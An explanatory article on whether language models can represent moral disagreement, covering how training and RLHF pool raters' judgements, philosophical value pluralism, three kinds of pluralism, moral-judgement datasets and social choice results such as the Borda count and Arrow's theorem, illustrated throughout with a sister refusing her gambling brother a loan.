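# Whether language models can reflect plural human moral values

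## What it would mean for a model to reflect plural values

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how much a grown child owes an ageing parent, or whether a small lie was wrong. People disagree about many of these questions, often without anyone having made an obvious mistake. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and social choice theorists (who study how to turn many people's opinions into one decision) have been asking whether a model's output can represent that disagreement. They first have to decide what would count as representing it, and there is more than one answer.

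Suppose a man who gambled away his sister's last loan asks her for another, and she refuses. Of 100 people who hear the story, 60 call her refusal acceptable and 40 call it unacceptable. Each answer is a *moral judgement*, a verdict by a person or a model that an act, a rule or a person is right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable. The 60–40 split is the *distribution of judgements*. If someone describes the case to a model and asks whether the sister acted acceptably, how should the model answer?

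### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It therefore builds an answer to a moral question one token at a time instead of looking it up in a stored list of verdicts.

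The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each position they compare the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and they adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. The penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, and the average penalty is called cross-entropy. Suppose a fraction *q* of the writers who discuss a case like the sister's call the refusal acceptable, and the model gives that word probability *p*. The average penalty is then −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. By this reasoning, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) offer as an approximation in *Position*, text prediction pulls a model towards the proportions in its text. Those proportions reflect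 people who wrote for the web, and may differ from those among any particular 100 people. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of the writers do not know they contributed.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with three more questions, as web pages often do. Developers therefore add *post-training*, in which they train the model first to imitate example answers and then on preferences. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices with a numerical score, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Some developers supplement or replace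 people's preferences with an AI model's. According to Ziems and colleagues, the annotators' judgements are called "human preferences" in the technical literature, but managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should apply.

The reward model turns many raters' preferences into one score, which is a form of *pooling* (combining many people's judgements into a single label, score or ranking). Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats the differences between raters as noise around an average. It also removes the pull towards *p* = *q*. If 60 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, a model that only maximised the score would always give the first answer. Developers usually reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. Even so, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that the usual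 post-training narrowed the range of answers.

One more setting affects what a user sees. The model first gives each possible token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model puts 0.60 on "acceptable" and 0.40 on "unacceptable". At *T* = 2 the figures become 0.55 and 0.45. At *T* = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and as *T* approaches zero "acceptable" wins every time. The same model can therefore look divided or unanimous, depending on a number that most users never see.

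Random sampling is the main reason one prompt yields different answers. Each early token also affects the tokens after it. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and if the first line mentions the brother's desperation, that may shape the verdict. Hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation and unannounced updates to the model also shift the probabilities. A single reply is thus one draw, like the answer of just one of the 100 people. It may show little about the model's *default response*, the answer it tends to give when the prompt names no perspective.

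### Disagreement, relativism and value pluralism

If 60 people give one answer and 40 give another, we learn something about those people, but we can't directly infer whether the sister acted acceptably or whether the question has an answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates an empirical claim from a philosophical one. The empirical claim, descriptive relativism, is that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and matter much more than whatever the societies agree on. This is a bold claim that some philosophers and empirical researchers dispute, and a disagreement over one loan is far from enough to prove it. The philosophical claim, metaethical relativism, is that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. On that view, "her refusal was acceptable" might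 be true in one society and false in another, but not true or false absolutely.

People have long argued from disagreement to a conclusion of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and inferred that nothing is good or bad by nature. The inference needs a further premise, usually that no amount of reasoning could settle the dispute. That premise looks doubtful in the sister's case, because some of the 40 may assume that the brother has stopped gambling and would change sides if they learned that he was at the casino last night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers also reject the popular idea that relativism obliges everyone to be tolerant.

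*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. A *value* is a consideration that someone treats as a reason across many cases, such as honesty or care. Monists hold that there is only one basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that utilitarians, for example, usually hold that only welfare or happiness matters in the end, and must then treat friendship and knowledge as means to it. The same entry classes the British philosopher W. D. Ross as a pluralist because he recognised several prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. The sister plausibly has a duty to help her brother and a duty not to feed a habit that is ruining him, and on Ross's view both can be real even though she can act on only one.

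According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin went further, holding that liberty can clash with equality, and mercy with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. He thought there was no common scale for weighing such values in the abstract, and no rule that always puts one of them first. This should worry anyone who trains models by maximising a score, because a single score puts all values on one scale. Sorensen and colleagues concede that most of machine learning is incompatible with the view that values cannot be traded off.

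Berlin insisted that he was not a relativist. He said a relativist treats moral differences like a preference for white or black coffee, where neither of us can understand the other. Berlin thought that people can understand one another's values across great distances, and that a shared humanity could not accept some practices, such as slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a gap in this contrast, since I can understand perfectly well that you like black coffee. Berlin needs a stronger kind of understanding, in which I feel that your value has some claim on me too. The loan example fits that description rather well, since presumably most of the 60 feel the pull of family loyalty but think that something else outweighs it here.

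People can disagree without value pluralism being true, and pluralists can agree. One hundred pluralists might all feel the conflict between loyalty and prudence and still all side with the sister. Two strict utilitarians might disagree about her because one expects the brother to pay his rent with the money and the other expects him to bet it. So the poll does not directly support value pluralism, and a model that reproduced its results perfectly might still misrepresent why people are torn.

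Reflecting plural values also raises the political question of how people who disagree should live under shared rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called "the fact of reasonable pluralism", meaning that people hold contrasting but reasonable beliefs about value. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He concludes that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than try to find the true ones. One candidate is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. For example, a religious believer may defend human rights because they consider life sacred, while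 a secular neighbour may defend them because they have reduced suffering.

A monist who thinks the 40 are wrong can accept this argument, because it does not depend on relativism or value pluralism. It does depend on the word "reasonable", which Rawls uses for people who are ready to live with others on fair terms and who see why honest reasoning can lead to different conclusions. He did not mean it to cover every opinion people hold.

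### Judgements, preferences and values

*Alignment* is researchers' term for making an AI system pursue the right aims. Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could align with. Suppose the sister asks an assistant to help her reply to her brother.

| Target | What the assistant would go by | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words, "write a refusal", taken literally | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
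| Expressed intentions | What she meant: a refusal that does not end the relationship | People intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Her past behaviour: she has always paid in the end, so it drafts a yes | Behaviour fits many explanations, and people want things that harm them or others |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well | Well-informed people can still have bad aims |
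| Interests | What would be best for her | What is best for her may wrong someone else |
| Values | What she morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Which values, and who chooses them? |

Gabriel favours the last target in the table because moral principles can include the other targets and limit them. They can also cover matters outside a user's wishes and interests, such as the welfare of animals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes existing efforts as relying heavily on preferences, which are nearer the middle of the table. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are inadequate, because they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

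The preferences used in post-training are even further removed from people's values. An annotator who compares two replies about the loan is choosing between pieces of writing. She may think the refusal was wrong and still prefer the reply that defends it, because it is clearer or kinder in tone. Her choice is then weak evidence of her moral judgement of the sister, and weaker evidence of her values.

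A count of verdicts also doesn't show what people value, because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons, or different verdicts out of the same concern. Of the 60 who accept the refusal, one may be thinking of the brother, who will sink deeper if the money keeps coming, and another of the sister's children, who need it. They share a verdict but differ in their *rationale*, the reason they give for it in words. One of the 40 may care about the brother exactly as the first person does but conclude that he needs a sign of trust. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". With that definition, a researcher can ask people about real choices and what guided them.

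A last distinction, which underlies the others, is between what people judge to be right and what is right. Sixty in a hundred people could call a refusal acceptable even if it is not. Gabriel argues that nobody can establish what is right only by studying what people judge, since those people could be mistaken. Whether a pooled judgement carries any moral authority of its own is a separate question.

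Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators should report the distribution of values a model expresses instead of grading it against what it ought to say. Johnson does not regard such reporting as neutral, because the choice of prompt and measure helps produce the result. Researchers must also choose whom to compare the model with, and careful measurement cannot settle that choice.

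### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want a model to reflect disagreement may want quite different behaviour from it. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the set of all reasonable answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers *W*(*x*), either as a set of answers or as one response that combines them. An answer counts as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The minority view of the loan surely counts as reasonable, since 40 people in 100 hold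 it. An Overton-pluralistic reply would explain why many people think the sister was entitled to refuse and why many others think she owed her brother another chance, but it need not say how many people hold each view.

*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to answer from a perspective the user names when it is instructed or conditioned to do so, which is called *steering*. The perspective comes from a permitted list and might be a philosophical school, a culture or a single value. The answer should be consistent with that perspective or follow from it. For example, the model should probably fault the sister if asked to judge the loan as someone who puts family loyalty first, and defend her if asked to judge it by the likely consequences for a gambler. A strict ethical theory may permit only one answer, but "people in Brazil" will disagree among themselves, and a faithful reply has to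 show that disagreement somehow.

*Distributional pluralism* requires the model to be as likely to give any answer *y* as a randomly chosen member of a stated population *G*. If *G* is our 100 people, the model should say "acceptable" in about 60 of every 100 runs and "unacceptable" in about 40. No single run has to mention the other answer.

The loan shows how a model can meet one of these standards and miss the rest.

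| Behaviour when asked about the loan | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out both views every time, even when the user asks for only one | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Says "acceptable" in 60 runs of 100 and "unacceptable" in 40, whatever perspective the user names | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Says "acceptable" in every run by default, but argues faithfully from any perspective on request | Fails | Passes | Fails |

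The second row fails the Overton test because a user who asks once gets one verdict and no hint of the other, even though 100 runs taken together include both. The first row fails the distributional test because each of the 100 people gave a verdict, and none replied with a balanced survey of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, and they do not ask one model to satisfy every definition at once.

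### When each kind is the wrong aim

In another version of the story, the sister, furious about the first loan, locks her brother in a cellar until he promises to repay it, and 4 people in 100 call this acceptable. A model that matched the population's answers would endorse false imprisonment about once in every 25 runs. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that proportional matching causes this problem, and suggest limiting the distribution to a range of reasonable answers.

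The result then depends on which views the Overton window includes. An Overton-pluralistic model should not present the cellar as a matter on which thoughtful people differ, since that would be false balance. A view held by four people in 100 is easy to leave out, but if 30 in 100 held it, in a place where families often settle debts by force, it would qualify on numbers alone. The definition therefore allows for further restrictions imposed from above, such as safety rules, which somebody has to write. This means that a measure that looked purely descriptive also involves a moral judgement about which views deserve a hearing. That judgement seems unavoidable and better made openly. For views that do belong in the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each one has, so that readers do not mistake a 95–5 split for an even one.

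Steering also requires someone to decide which perspectives to permit. A novelist may have good reason to ask how the sister would defend the cellar to herself, but a developer may still not want a model to argue for cruelty on request. Even a permitted perspective can be misrepresented when its label is too broad. Asked to answer "as a Catholic" or "as a Nigerian", a model may produce a stereotype that few Catholics or Nigerians would recognise. A model that follows the sister's lead is useful if she wants help writing down a view she already holds, but much less useful if she wants to find out whether that view is sound.

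Her purpose also matters to the other two standards. If she is undecided and wants to think it through, a reply in the Overton style serves her best. If she has made up her mind and needs a short message to her brother, a summary of different opinions would not help. A distributional model would serve her badly in either case, because its advice would depend on a random draw and might be the opposite if she asked again. But a researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey needs that spread of answers, and has no use for a model that replies to every item with a careful discussion of both sides.

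That researcher knows whose answers the model should match, but this is much harder to say for a general assistant with users in every country. The 60–40 split describes one imagined group of 100, and it might well be reversed among people who expect relatives to share whatever money they have. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a system like ChatGPT, but do not name one. They add that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

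## Collecting human moral judgements and deciding whether to pool them

The 60–40 split over the loan is invented. To get a real figure for a similar case, researchers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how much of each answer to keep. The last decision gets the least attention, but it limits how the data can be used later. If a dataset stores only one label for each case, its users can't tell whether the raters split 60–40 or agreed completely.

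### Surveys and forced choices

Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have put a common questionnaire to national samples in dozens of countries. Several questions are moral, such as how far divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes can be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that much of the variation in the answers lies along two dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The survey records the distribution of opinion within each country, which a test of distributional pluralism needs. But its questions are about kinds of act rather than particular cases, and a respondent who puts family first may still side with the sister once she hears about the casino.

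The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which Atari, Haidt and colleagues published in 2023, measures something closer to values. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, and the ratings yield six scores: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. These scores might help explain why the 60 and the 40 differ. They can't replace the poll, because people who share a concern can still reach different verdicts.

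The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects judgements only about specific cases. Visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analysed 40 million of these decisions, which came from more than two million people according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018). Because the site varies the number, age and other features of the possible victims, the researchers could estimate how much each feature sways people. They also found three broad clusters of countries with different patterns of choice. However, every visitor must pick one of two outcomes, and nobody can reject both, ask the car to choose at random or give a reason. The visitors also selected themselves, so they aren't a representative sample of any country.

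### Crowd labels

Machine learning researchers usually want many thousands of labelled cases, and often pay online workers to write and judge them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality for the ETHICS dataset, described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). In the commonsense part, a model must predict whether the narrator of a story clearly should not have acted as they did. To keep the cases clear, the team avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. Five workers relabelled each short scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and these needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The team put about 1,000 stories that had split voters roughly in half in a separate unlabelled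 set to test whether a model can recognise disagreement.

The procedure suits its purpose of testing whether models grasp widely shared judgements. But it makes agreement look more common than it is, partly because it removes hard cases and partly because four of five relabellers can agree by chance on a case that divides the population. Suppose a worker had submitted the loan story, and the five relabellers were drawn at random from a population that splits 60–40 in favour of "acceptable". The chance that at least four of them say "acceptable" is 5 × 0.6<sup>4</sup> × 0.4 + 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 33.7%. The chance that at least four say "unacceptable" is 8.7%. So the story would enter the dataset as a clear case 42.4% of the time, and about a fifth of those times it would carry the minority's verdict. Such a case would almost never pass the Reddit rule, with its 100 votes.

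Hendrycks and colleagues also asked ten workers in India to relabel each short test scenario. The majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspected that many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. However, scenarios that the original raters disagreed about had already been removed, and the majority verdict hides any disagreement among the Indian workers.

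Newer projects still filter this way. For example, *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset covering the same five areas, leaves out examples with split evaluations. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that filtering removes exactly the cases that reveal a conflict of values, so models learn to imitate a consensus that never existed. The objection is persuasive for training data but weaker for a test of basic competence, where an answer key is useful and the test doesn't have to cover all of morality.

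For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected rules instead of verdicts. They showed workers one-sentence situations from Reddit, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories, and asked for one to five rules of thumb about each, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". A single situation can have conflicting rules, so this method comes closer to recording a conflict of values than any count of verdicts does. For the loan, workers might have written both that it is good to help family and that it is fine to stop lending to a gambler.

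The dataset is much weaker on how many people hold each view, because Forbes and colleagues mostly asked workers to guess. A worker estimated what share of people would agree with a rule, in five bands from under 1% to over 90%. When 50 workers annotated each of 400 rules, women tended to predict slightly more agreement than men, and people in cities slightly more than people in rural areas. The label for how good or bad an action is doesn't record the annotator's own opinion either, because Forbes and colleagues told annotators to transcribe the judgement already in the rule. The release does seem to include the separate annotations, since Wan, Kim and Kang, in *SChem_Disagreement*, reprocessed the dataset to include labels for annotators' disagreement.

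Later work has reused both collections. A team that included most of the Social Chemistry 101 researchers merged material from both into the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data for the moral-judgement model Delphi. More recently, *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) sorted texts from Social Chemistry 101 and other datasets into value categories by a vote among seven language models. People decided only the cases the models left unresolved, so the pooled judgements came mostly from models.

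### Ratings with the rater attached

A typical dataset for post-training records which of two replies a rater preferred, but little or nothing about the rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes that information. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held conversations with language models. Some conversations were on any subject, some on a topic close to the participant's values, and some on an issue that divides people around them. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was stored as a number from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous identifier links each score to the rater's profile.

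These links let researchers check whether people of different backgrounds want different answers to the same question. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of conversations that began "Does God exist?", from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. In clusters like this one, where the opening question was effectively the same, people still preferred different replies. But the scores measure more than moral agreement. Refusals lowered a reply's score, and disclaimers about being an AI without personal opinions lowered it less. Because participants chose their own topics, two people seldom judged the same set of replies.

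In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) closed this gap with a dataset named Community Alignment. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people chose among the same four replies, so each of these prompts has its own small distribution of choices. Raters also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues identified another problem, which recruiting better raters would not solve. If a user tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss", some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four replies they can choose from are secular, the data cannot record the religious users' preference. The team sampled sets of four replies from 21 models in the usual way and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked a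 model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They then trained models on simulated preferences for each kind of value. Training on the usual replies barely moved the models towards the chosen value, but models trained on the varied replies beat their originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

| Source | Who answered | What they supplied | Do individual answers survive? |
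|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 2017–22 wave | More than 90,000 adults, in national samples from over 60 countries | Answers to fixed questions | Yes |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 | 3,902 people in 19 populations, in the main cross-cultural study | 36 self-ratings each | Yes |
| Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues | Self-selected visitors from 233 countries and territories | 40 million choices between two outcomes | Yes |
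| ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues | English-speaking workers in the US, Canada and Britain, and Reddit voters | Labels for more than 130,000 examples | No, only the pooled label |
| Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues | 137 workers, 89% of them white and 94% with ten or more years in the US | 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations | Yes, but only some rules have several annotators |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, with a skew towards white, Western and educated people | Scores in 8,011 conversations | Yes, with a profile of each rater |
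| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English | Yes |

### What a majority label leaves out

A researcher who has individual answers can keep the full distribution or pool the answers into a single result. The distribution is enough to describe a population, but other uses require a single result. A content filter either blocks a message or lets it through, a test needs an answer key, and RLHF needs a number to maximise.

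Pooling the loan verdicts by majority yields the label "acceptable", the same label a 99–1 split would yield. Suppose 20 of the 100 people grew up in households where relatives share whatever they have, and 18 of those 20 fault the sister, compared with only 22 of the other 80. The label would not show that one group rejects the majority verdict nine to one. It also omits the reasons on both sides.

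The choice also affects training, even when the people and the training method stay the same. The 100 separate answers pull a model towards giving "acceptable" a probability of 0.6, for the reason given in the previous section. The majority label pulls that probability, *p*, towards 1, because the penalty is −log *p*, which keeps falling until *p* = 1.

The mean does better on a yes-or-no question, because an average of 0.6 shows that 60% of people said yes. On a longer scale it can mislead. If people rate how wrong the refusal was from 1 to 10, a mean of 5.5 could come from 100 people who all chose 5 or 6, or from 50 who chose 1 and 50 who chose 10.

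Pooling is useful because some of the 40 people may have misread the story or clicked the wrong button, and combining many answers reduces that kind of error. On a factual question, such as whether the story mentions a casino, nearly all disagreement is error. Disagreement about the loan presumably also includes real differences in moral judgement, but one round of answers can't separate these from errors. Asking the same people again a week later would help, since people with settled views should repeat their answers and people who clicked at random often won't.

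### One set of rankings, two winners

People judging the sister's refusal have only two options, but people advising her could also suggest a compromise. Suppose the 100 people rank three courses of action. One of these, "with conditions", might mean that she pays her brother's landlord directly.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Refuse | Lend with conditions | Lend freely |
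| 40 people | Lend with conditions | Lend freely | Refuse |

Majority rule compares the options in pairs. Refusing beats lending with conditions by 60 to 40 and beats lending freely by the same margin, so refusing wins. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third. Refusing gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, lending with conditions gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and lending freely gets 40 × 1 = 40, so lending with conditions wins.

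Majority rule gives 60 people their favourite and leaves 40 with the option they like least. The Borda count picks an option that nobody ranks last, but this result depends on lending freely being on the list, even though it is nobody's first choice. Without it, a first place earns one point and a second place none, so refusing wins by 60 to 40. Whoever writes the list therefore has some power over the outcome.

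### The vote inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model rarely describe the process as an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, under some idealising assumptions, it is one, and that the voting rule is the Borda count. The usual reward model gives each reply *a* a score *u*(*a*) and predicts the chance that a rater prefers *a* to another reply *b* as

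P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))).

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes sense if all raters share one scale of quality and make random errors in reading it. It doesn't allow for 60 raters wanting one thing and 40 wanting another. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity. Another is the criterion each rater used, when a developer mixes answers from raters judging helpfulness with answers from raters judging harmlessness.

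The proof relies on the fact that, with the best-fitting scores, each reply's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its observed win rates. (A common adjustment that discourages extreme scores changes the totals but not the order.) A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by total win rate. In the loan example, lending with conditions beats refusing in 40% of comparisons and lending freely in 100%, for a total of 1.4. Refusing beats each of the other two in 60%, for a total of 1.2. Lending freely beats refusing in 40% and never beats lending with conditions, for a total of 0.4. Multiplying these totals by 100 gives the Borda points.

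If we set the score for refusing at 0, the best fit gives lending with conditions a score of about 0.31 and lending freely about −1.24. The reward model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer lending with conditions to refusing 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. More answers from the same population would not correct the error. The model could match both 60–40 splits only by giving the two kinds of lending equal scores, but everyone prefers lending with conditions to lending freely.

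The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every reply any score, and raters who see every pair equally often. Real comparison data doesn't fully meet these assumptions. If most raters chose between refusing and lending with conditions, and few saw the third option, refusing could come out ahead. A developer who changes which pairs raters see may therefore change the winner without noticing that this is a choice about values.

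The Borda count can also ignore how much the outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their clicks to leave the grants out, which saves the majority a little reading but may keep a poorer student from going to college.

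In that case the majority's choice differs from the option with the highest average benefit, but an option that wins on both measures can still lose the Borda count. Suppose 60 people value option A at 10 and the other 40 value it at 0. Ninety people, including those 60, value option B at 3, and the other ten value it at 1. Everyone values option C at 2. Option A has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it beats each rival by 60 votes to 40. Option B still wins the Borda count, with 130 points to A's 120.

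No analysis of the comparisons can reliably recover the averages. In one population, a reply might benefit half the raters by 3 and harm the other half by 1, compared with saying nothing, so that it does good on average. In another, it might benefit half by 1 and harm the other half by 3, so that it does harm on average. Exactly half the raters choose the reply in both populations, so the data are identical.

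Raters also have a reason to misreport. If 21 of the 60 people who want the sister to refuse falsely rank lending with conditions last, that option's total drops from 140 to 119 and refusing wins with 120.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a spread of scores for each reply. A wide spread suggests that something hidden divides the raters. They tested this on a dataset where half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. In one variant, the replies themselves could explain 0.53 of the variation in scores for the mixed data, against 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate halves. Using a pessimistic score from the bottom of each reply's spread, another variant preferred the harmful reply for 13% of jailbreak prompts (messages that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), against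 25% for an ordinary reward model. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. The experiment used 2023 methods on small models, but the logic doesn't depend on the model's size. A wide spread shows that raters differ but not who differs from whom, so identifiers like those in PRISM are still worth collecting.

Researchers also have fewer ways to pool judgements if a dataset doesn't link each rater's answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if a dataset preserves only the percentage of raters who prefer each option in each pair, a researcher can still compute pairwise majorities or the Borda count. Among rules that award points by rank, however, the Borda count is essentially the only one that can be computed from those percentages. Even counting first choices requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

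### When the pooled reasons contradict the pooled verdict

Researchers who collect reasons along with verdicts also face the discursive dilemma. Suppose the sister once said that she would always help her brother. Three judges agree that her refusal was wrong if and only if she made a promise and it was still binding after he gambled away the last loan.

| | Did she make a promise? | Was it binding? | Was the refusal wrong? |
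|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

(Judge C thinks that her words were not a promise, but that a promise of that kind would have been binding.) Each judge's own answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not, because together they imply that there was a binding promise and that breaking it was not wrong.

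The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual answers, gives all judges equal weight, and settles each question only by the answers to that question, using the same rule for all questions. A group must therefore relax at least one of these requirements. It can vote on the promise and on whether it was binding, and then deduce that the refusal was wrong, even though two of the three judges think it wasn't. Or it can vote only on the verdict and give up having an agreed rationale.

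A developer who trains a model separately on majority verdicts and on majority answers about reasons could build the contradiction into it. Its answer to the sister might be that she had made a binding promise and that breaking it was fine. Keeping each judge's answers together avoids this, because the model can then learn three coherent positions.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result about pooling comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published it in the early 1950s. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, and look for a rule that turns their individual rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow asked for five things:

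- The rule works for any rankings that people might submit (unrestricted domain).
- The collective ranking covers all the options and is transitive, so that if refusing ranks above lending with conditions, and that ranks above lending freely, then refusing ranks above lending freely.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too (the Pareto condition).
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
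- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda count fails independence. In the loan example, adding the option of lending freely reversed the order of refusing and lending with conditions, though nobody had changed their mind about those two.

Majority rule does not guarantee a transitive ranking. Suppose a third of people rank refusing first, then lending with conditions, then lending freely. Another third rank lending with conditions first, then lending freely, then refusing. The rest rank lending freely first, then refusing, then lending with conditions, perhaps because they find conditions between siblings insulting. Two-thirds then prefer refusing to lending with conditions, two-thirds prefer lending with conditions to lending freely, and two-thirds prefer lending freely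 to refusing, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Collective judgement can still be meaningful, although people sometimes take the theorem to show otherwise. If the options lie on a line from strict to generous, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The original 60 and 40 fit this pattern. However, many moral questions have more than one dimension, so there is no guarantee that the next one will fit the pattern too.

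Arrow's rules also use only rankings. If scores meant the same thing for everyone, a rule could average them or give priority to whoever is worst off. But one rater's 70 may express as much enthusiasm as another's 90. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because it captures intensity, and they concede that its scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

### Protecting people who lose the vote

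Choosing a model that raises average satisfaction can leave a minority worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if a random sample of 100 Americans from their study chose one language model for everybody. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction in the whole population was higher than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off. No single model suited most people, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four on offer.

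One response is to choose the option that gives the worst-off group the highest score, a rule called maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. Suppose the 60 score refusing at 9 out of 10 and lending with conditions at 6, while the 40 score them at 1 and 7. The lowest score is 1 for refusing and 6 for lending with conditions, so maximin picks lending with conditions.

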